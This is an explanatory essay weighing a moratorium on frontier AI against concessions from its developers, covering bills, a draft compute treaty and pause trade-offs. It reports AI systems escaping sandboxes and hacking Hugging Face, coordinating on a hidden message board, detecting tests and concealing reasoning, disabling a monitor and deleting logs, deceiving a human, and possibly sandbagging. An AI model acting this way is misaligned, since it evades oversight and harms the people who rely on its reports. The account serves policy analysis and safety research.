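# Pausing frontier AI or winning concessions from its developers: which demands are realistic

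## What are the competing demands, and what makes one realistic?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, do most of that work. Many people, including some who run or work for these companies, want them to go more slowly, but they disagree about what to ask for. One camp wants a moratorium, or pause, which would halt the development of AI beyond a stated limit for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The other wants concessions, which are specific duties and limits that a developer accepts under pressure while development continues.

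The two camps had a short public exchange on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked for legal limits on frontier development but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely. That night Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied on social media, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reported. He pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September to permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental work).

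In American politics, "AI moratorium" can also mean a ban on state AI laws, which is close to the opposite of a pause on AI development. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban of this kind in 2025, and the press called it the moratorium. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how a compromise cut the ban to five years but collapsed within about a day, after which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. Its supporters still pursue the same aim under the name of preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

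### How a frontier model is made

Developers start with pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and other data. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers improve this with further training, in which people or automated graders score the model's attempts at tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Developers also use this training to turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

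The company then uses the model internally, often well before releasing it to the public. Staff test it for dangerous abilities and also use it to write code and run experiments.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More compute has generally produced more capable models. It also requires chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can measure more easily than a model's abilities. Compute is therefore a popular measure for setting limits on developers, although better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute.

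Internal use includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. People use the term for two different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said this was already starting across the industry. Casar means the full form, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A company can be far along in the partial form while the full form remains hypothetical, so a politician and an executive who both oppose "recursive self-improvement" may want quite different laws.

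### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 midterms

The demand for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the results. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute and legal liability for harm that AI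 causes.

No pause followed. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), the institute's head, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had done more. He listed President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. These resemble the letter's smaller requests but not its main one. It is hard to judge how much the letter contributed to them, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

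Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July.

That company was Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. During cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, the agents got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, Axios reported in *AI's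 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei puts the economic damage at next to nothing. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers in six to twelve months, but that is one executive's extrapolation. The incident itself supports a narrower point that matters for choosing demands. A law requiring tests only before public release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because that model had never been released.

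The company heads publicly changed their positions on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay at ten in the morning. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. None of this amounted to support for a moratorium. Amodei wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show the whole thing was a bid for rules in their own favour or an election-season stunt.

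In November, Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. It also covers a new group, Irreplaceable, which in early December began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

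### The demands on one scale

Many possible demands fall between Amodei's essay and Irreplaceable's campaign, and Congress had begun to consider some of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the last of which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists the main demands from weakest to strongest, with an example of each from late 2026.

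| Demand | What it means for a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report incidents and publish what it knows about a model's risks | Mandatory incident reporting, one of the leading ideas in Congress |
| Testing and audits | Let outsiders examine its models and practices | Independent evaluations under the FRONTIER Act |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of the work on its successors for a set time | Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days |
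| Capability threshold | Meet a standard or obtain a licence before a model above a stated level goes further | Licences for advanced models under the MONITOR Act |
| Conditional pause | Stop when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability | A government power to halt a model that has become too hard to contain |
| Moratorium | Stop all development beyond a stated limit | Irreplaceable's campaign |
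| Permanent ban | Never build the system | The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill |

The order is rough because a demand's details can move it several rows up or down. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the six-month moratorium might have had little effect on the leading company. A licensing requirement could affect it far more if the regulator refused to grant a licence.

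The two strategies overlap on the conditional pause. Amodei rejects a pause, but one concession he supports is giving the US government the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, and would then give way to a licensing system in which developers would need federal approval to release an advanced model.

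The main remaining difference between a conditional pause and a moratorium is the default. A conditional pause lets work continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, while a moratorium stops work until someone shows that continuing is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, puts the burden of proof on developers by calling for a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

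The choice of default would matter less if tests could reliably show which models were dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to identify dangerous models reliably, Common Dreams reports. If they are right, a pause triggered by test results may come too late or not at all, which strengthens the case for stopping by default. But a moratorium would hold back a lot of harmless work if reliable testing is possible.

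### Three tests of a realistic demand

To be realistic, a demand must be adoptable, enforceable and effective, however popular it is. It is adoptable if the people with the power to grant it could agree to it, enforceable if someone could detect breaches and stop them, and effective if it would reduce the risk it is meant to reduce.

Amodei's waiting period plausibly passes two of these tests and fails the third. It looks adoptable because the head of a leading developer is asking for it and the incoming Congress is friendlier to regulation than the last, although President Trump has resisted federal limits and could veto a law. It also looks enforceable within the United States. Amodei wants each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's, who could see which models the company's researchers were using.

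A waiting period would stop a runaway loop in which each model produces a better one within days, but it would do much less to slow rapid, ordinary progress. If every new model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, developers could still build about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and the rule would not limit how much each model improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and the generation counts above support his claim for the waiting period alone.

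Other demands fail different tests. In September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The companies adopted it without resistance, but it is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. The 2023 letter had trouble with two tests. Its signatories asked for a verifiable pause without explaining in the letter how to verify it, and the leading laboratories did not agree to stop.

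A demand's chances of being adopted can also change quickly, so a judgement about them needs a date. In June 2025, Republican leaders in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. As of December 2026, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve.

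## What exactly would a moratorium forbid?

A moratorium has to specify what must stop (training runs, research, chip production or the use of finished models), whom it binds, what triggers it and how long it lasts. Its effect depends on these choices, and two people who both want "a pause" can disagree on every one of them.

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction but not restrict AI research. The moratorium would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends it, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would limit the supply of compute in later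 years, but companies could keep training stronger models in the data centres they already had.

### Four kinds of pause

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted the proposals into four kinds in *Pause For Thought* (2023). In a simple pause, everyone stops for a set period, as proposed in the 2023 letter. This is easy to explain and can start at once, but it ends on a fixed date regardless of what researchers have learned by then.

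A surgical pause is timed to do the most good. Developers continue until their models are advanced enough for safety researchers to learn from, and stop before the models become too dangerous to handle. Amodei's complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from is an argument about this timing. Recognising the right moment and acting on it quickly is difficult. A conditional pause tries to settle the timing in advance by specifying what would trigger the halt.

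Under a regulatory pause, the government holds back advanced models until they comply with its rules, so the pause's length depends on how quickly officials write the rules and developers meet them. A total stop has no planned end and lasts until people know how to build the technology safely, which could take decades.

Alexander's types of pause differ mainly in when they begin and end, but many of the loopholes depend on which activities a pause covers. A limit on training runs leaves researchers free to look for better methods. A ban on public release doesn't cover internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in began. A ban on research would close the first gap, but research is largely ideas, code and small experiments, which are much harder to define and monitor than a data center.

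### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill combines two of Alexander's types, a total stop for superintelligence and a regulatory pause for advanced systems short of it.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on Wednesday 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) gives that date in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and on the same day Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a newly unveiled proposal that did not yet have a number. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives 3 September, but the release from Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, only announced "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also noted that the full text was not yet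 out.

The text permanently bans building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which, according to Stan, it defines in two ways. One is AI that outperforms people at mental work in most domains or on most tasks, and the other is AI that could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Meeting either definition is enough, so a system with quite narrow abilities would count if they were enough to disempower people.

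ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, praised the part of the definition about overpowering the government, according to *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The group liked that it targets AI that could cause extinction without specifying in advance how such a system would work. But regulators can't safely test a model by letting it try to overthrow a government, so they would have to judge from lesser abilities.

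The bill also bans some of those lesser abilities directly. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article that criticises the bill based on its text. Deployment includes use inside the company. The characteristics include automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

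An adviser who helped draft the bill said it aimed to prevent recursive self-improvement, TRT Haber reports. But the text uses the term only once and does not define it, as Reason points out, so the bill has to rely on the item about automating research to achieve that aim. The word "possess" also extends the bill well beyond developers, so an organisation that downloaded a model with a listed trait could break the law without having trained anything.

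The temporary pause would start at once and apply to advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, Stan reports. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure, so the threshold is close to the 2023 letter's. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The pause has no end date because it could not end until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running.

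After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan to the department before developing a system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built anyway.

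Individuals who violate the bill could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. This matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a company that suspected its next model would have a listed ability and trained it anyway might be liable even if it never wanted that ability.

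The ban would not bind a laboratory in China. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence in other countries.

### Would the bill outlaw models already in use?

The sponsors' descriptions of the ban changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and does not mention modification.

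Today's leading models would probably fall under the early wording, which only requires a system to match people at a broad range of tasks. They write software, translate, summarise legal documents and solve mathematical problems at least as well as many people who do so professionally, and that is a broad range on any ordinary reading.

Under the later wording, a company would have a much better defence. It could concede that its model beats people at many things but point to kinds of work in which good professionals still do better. Whether the defence succeeded would depend on which people the court compared the model with. Current models would be far more likely to count as superintelligent if compared with an average adult than with a skilled specialist in each field. The outcome would also depend on whether the court counted individual tasks or whole fields, because the bill's text,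 in Stan's account, refers to "domains or tasks". A model could outdo people at most short written tasks and still trail them in many fields.

Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing. Roll Call reports that he said in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The bill's definition is unrelated to that usage.

The precursor list makes the choice between the two wordings much less important in practice. The sponsors said in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier laboratories are building today.

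The evidence on the research item is strong but leaves some room for argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way. A defence lawyer could reply that automating the process means automating all of it, and that a model that writes code while people choose the experiments automates only part of it. The sponsors' press release weakens that reading, though a judge would give more weight to the statute.

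It is harder to exempt existing models from the item on deception. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, in a test before its release, told a hired worker it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. If a capacity to deceive humans is understood in its plain sense, GPT-4 already had it.

So the bill comes much closer to an immediate ban on leading models than Casar's assurance suggests. TRT Haber reports a similar objection from Caleb Max, who heads an association that favours business-friendly AI laws. He said some executives might say they had already passed the threshold, which would make the bill a de facto ban on AI. Max has an interest in the outcome, but the sponsors' press release supports his point. The sponsors could fix this by setting a measurable level for each trait or by exempting models already in use. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" aimed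 only at recursive self-improvement, which would need the definition this bill lacks.

### A draft treaty that counts operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) avoids most of these arguments by setting its main limits in terms of compute. The paper contains the full text of an example agreement, with detailed commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Each government would bind the companies in its territory.

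The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must first report it to an international technical body, which can inspect the code, monitor the training or refuse permission. Smaller runs need no report. Further training of an existing model is limited to 10²³ operations. Without that limit, companies could keep improving their existing large models, many of which took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train.

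These limits are low. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the largest new model the agreement permits would take only about three times as much compute. That limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar pause and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office puts at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act uses its threshold to decide which developers to regulate, not to stop them.

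The case for a low limit is that training methods keep improving. If the parties set the limit at the size of today's largest training runs, developers could use better methods to build much stronger models without exceeding it. But a low limit would also rule out many models that would have been harmless.

The chip rules support the training limits. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips introduced in 2022, would have to keep them in a facility that the international body monitors, and the body would track new chips from the factory onwards. The limit of 16 is sensible because the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could complete a run that needed a report without being detected, but hardly a forbidden one. At about 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so they would reach the reporting threshold in under three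 weeks but would need about five years to reach the ban.

The obvious way around this is to link many small clusters in different places, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This includes better ways to train frontier models, ways to spread a training run across scattered machines or consumer hardware, and designs for more efficient AI chips. A scientist could break these rules without building a model. The same techniques also make ordinary AI products cheaper, so someone would have to rule on many borderline projects.

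An appendix sets out stages for building slowly to the full agreement, and another covers ways to find existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring. This gradual order makes sense, because a limit on training means little while nobody knows where the chips are. The American bill, by contrast, would begin its pause before the department that is supposed to oversee advanced AI had any staff.

### One company under both texts

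Suppose a company runs a large model for paying customers, and the model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The company wants to fine-tune it (train it a little further) to read medical records, which would take 10²¹ operations. It also wants to train a small new model to sort email, which would take 10²³ operations.

| Activity | Temporary pause in the bill | Precursor ban in the bill | Draft international agreement |
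|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the large model | Forbidden if the original training counts | Forbidden if the model has a listed trait | Allowed |
| Train the small model | Allowed | Allowed unless the model has a listed trait | Allowed after a report, if the international body agrees |
| Run the large model for customers | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the model has a listed trait | Allowed on monitored chips |

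The fine-tuning is the awkward case for the bill because it takes little computation but produces a model with more than 10²⁵ operations of total training. If the pause counted only the new work, a developer could keep improving a large model in instalments, each below the limit. Counting all the training would halt a hospital supplier's minor adjustment as well as a laboratory's attempt at a successor. The FRONTIER Act explicitly adds the original training run to any later "substantial modification". The draft agreement handles the case better by setting a separate ceiling for further training, since this job uses only a hundredth of what that ceiling permits.

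The treaty is stricter than the pause for the small model. At 10²³ operations, the email sorter is at a hundredth of the American limit, but the treaty requires a report and approval. The bill's precursor ban could still apply to it, because that ban depends on what a system can do. This is plausible if the company trains the small model on the large one's answers, a common technique that can pass on some of the larger model's abilities.

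The choice of text matters most for the company's existing business. The pause covers development, so on its own it would probably let the company keep running the large model. The precursor ban also covers possession and deployment. If its sponsors are right about what current models can do, the company would have to withdraw the model from its customers and could not lawfully keep a copy. Under the draft agreement, customers would notice little at first, but the company could not train a replacement even a tenth as large.

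## What could a moratorium achieve?

A moratorium doesn't make any model safer. It gives people time, so the case for it depends on what they would do with the time and what the wait would cost. Written out as an argument, the case has three premises:

1. Work on making AI safe lags behind work on making it capable.
2. Extra time would narrow the gap.
3. A pause would provide that time at an acceptable cost.

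Amodei accepts that safety work is behind and that time would help, but he wants a slowdown instead of a halt. Others reject the argument because they think the dangers are remote.

### Does safety work lag behind?

Much safety work is alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Developers can train a model to behave well, and can monitor it and restrict its access so that it does little harm if the training fails.

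Sloan (2026), in *pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Hugging Face attack supports his view on monitoring. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to a shared message board, and it found the board only after the attack, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

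Tests are also becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that worries about AI risk, reports in the podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test means little if the model knows it is a test. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

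In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its own models will get out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The rating is the company's own assessment and is still low, but it would not have risen if safety work were keeping up with the models. Safety work may still be falling further behind, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

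There is good evidence of a lag, some of it from people with a commercial reason to deny it, but it is much less certain how dangerous the lag is. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than Amodei, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The argument for a pause is mainly about future models.

### What would researchers do with the time?

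Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but in September he called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, and they used it for alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal.

He named four priorities for that time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Without newer models, researchers could do more on some of these than on others.

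In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) says operational excellence covers monitoring, sandboxing (isolating a model from systems it shouldn't touch), data problems and the upkeep of training environments. None of this requires a newer model. A company can check the agents it already runs for another secret message board. It could also do this without a pause, but a pause would help mainly because its engineers would no longer be rushing to finish the next model.

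Alignment research often requires more training, but that training can start from existing models. For an Anthropic study published on 1 September, researchers trained a model, which they called Hacker-Opus, in 80 environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They then gave it a hard proof to complete in real coding sessions while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't solve the problem honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. Ball reports that it tried to get around its controls in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. The original model did so in 0% and 2%, respectively.

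Hacker-Opus was a deliberately broken model, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic's products behave this way. But the comparison with the starting version suggests that flawed training environments can produce serious misbehaviour, and developers can act on that now. A moratorium would need to leave room for such experiments. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow a limited amount of further training on a large model. Read literally, the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on systems that can hack past restrictions might make it a crime to create Hacker-Opus.

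Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and researchers already have many models they don't understand. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), that AI as a whole was ahead of the effort to understand it. He said he would bet that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability could be used to reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models. If he was right, an extra year or two would help but might end before the method was ready.

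Testing depends most on newer models. Researchers can use Astra to work on tests that a model doesn't recognise as tests. But more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding problems, so a test that finds these problems in every current model could miss them in the next one. Developers can't find out whether it would without training that model, which a moratorium would forbid.

All four priorities could therefore make progress during a pause, though testing would eventually run short of material. People disagree much more about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would require many years of slower development, even allowing for companies' plans to have AI speed up the safety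 research. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it plausible in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world should spend decades either paused or taking small steps with pauses between them.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. Amodei is talking about greatly reducing the risk, while Lifland wants high confidence that a superintelligent system would be aligned. The rest of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, said in 2023 that it could be anything from trivial to impossible, with much of the probability between the difficulty of the steam engine and that of the Apollo programme. He also warned that a world where alignment is easy could look much like one where it is impossible. Setting a fixed length for a pause requires a guess about how hard the problem is, and nobody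 has good evidence for choosing the length.

### A year's pause may gain less than a year

How much a pause delays dangerous AI depends on which work stops. Lifland's group modelled a company delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its research. The median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

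The group also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and come from a group that wants a pause, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that a halt to training gains little time if research continues.

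A lasting cap on the size of training runs would do more than a six-week delay. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were worth roughly another threefold increase a year. Together, these increased effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) about 13.5-fold a year.

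If a moratorium froze compute but let algorithms keep improving, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of 13.5-fold. Because this growth is exponential, the relative speed of progress is the ratio of the logarithms, log 3 / log 13.5, or about 42%. A dangerous model that had been five years away would then be about twelve years away, and one that had been a year away would be about two years and four months away.

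A cap therefore gains more time the earlier it begins. The estimate is rough and now old. AI models help with research, so algorithms may be improving faster than threefold a year, which would reduce the gain. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap would probably slow their progress too. A moratorium that also restricted research would gain more time, if governments could enforce it.

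### Should a pause start now or later?

Some people who want a pause favour a conditional one that would begin later. Their main argument is that researchers would then have stronger models to work with. Stronger models show more of the behaviour that researchers need to study, and they are also better research assistants. A year of research with a model just short of dangerous could produce as much progress as several years with a weak one.

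They also argue that more people may support a halt, and a longer one, as evidence of danger accumulates. Many who would oppose stopping AI today would agree that nobody should build a model that is clearly very dangerous, and a company can accept a future limit without giving up anything it already does. One version of such a limit, from 2023, would have stopped a developer once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. The developer could have resumed after showing that it had dealt with the risk.

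The argument about better assistants became more concrete in August 2026, when Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If AI can do such work, a pause that starts with better AI researchers could achieve more each month. But someone has to find a failure before anyone can mitigate it, and the most worrying failures in a stronger model are those it hides. An AI system that is good at alignment research is probably also good at making models more capable, so waiting for better AI researchers also brings the danger closer. Developers would also rely on models whose own alignment was in doubt.

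The main objection to waiting is that a later pause starts closer to the danger and may come too late. Karnofsky already held this view in 2023. Amodei thought at the time that there was little to learn, but Karnofsky believed researchers could learn a huge amount from the models that existed then. He also thought it was hard to rule out a catastrophe from a modestly larger model or from better techniques applied after training. He worried that if someone stole a model and it spread widely, later techniques could make it more dangerous, and nobody could recall it.

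Developers have since built much stronger models without a catastrophe, and researchers have better material to study. This supports Amodei's view that 2023 was too early for a moratorium, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong to worry, since he claimed only that nobody could rule out a disaster.

A later pause also needs a trigger that works. A model that recognises tests might deliberately underperform on the one meant to set off the halt. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Supporters of a conditional pause could set the trigger low enough to halt development well before a model becomes dangerous, but lowering it brings their proposal closer to an immediate pause.

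Governments are slow as well. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and even a national law may take months to come into force after it passes. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months of his September essay, a government that waits for clear proof before drafting a law will probably act too late.

The case for waiting was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei describes current models as a gold mine, which removes most of his old objection to pausing, and Hacker-Opus is an example of what researchers can learn from them. The remaining argument for waiting is that next year's models would be better assistants. That benefit has to be weighed against another year of faster progress towards the danger. Lifland concludes that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. A government that doubts this could still define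 what would trigger a pause and set up enforcement now, since both take time.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Every effective pause, however well governments design it, delays whatever good the next models would have done. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The ChinaTalk episode raises the question of how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

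Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if the pause delayed a cure for every cancer by the full eighteen months, about 15 million people would die who could have been saved. This is a rough upper limit. The real number would almost certainly be lower, because the estimate assumes that the next models would lead to such cures and that laboratory work and clinical trials would not delay them anyway.

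A pause could save lives by reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so reducing that chance by 0.2 percentage points would save about 16 million lives on average. On these numbers, a reduction of about that size would justify an eighteen-month pause even at the highest estimate of cancer deaths from the delay. Including other diseases and poverty would increase the reduction needed, while counting future generations would make it much smaller.

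Whether a pause would meet that threshold depends on how large someone thinks the risk is. An Anthropic researcher who quit in September put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, The Indian Express reports. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and in much the same way as they were then. For people with such views, removing even a small part of the risk would justify the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million can't justify it on these grounds, because that is far less than the fifth of a percentage point a pause would have to remove.

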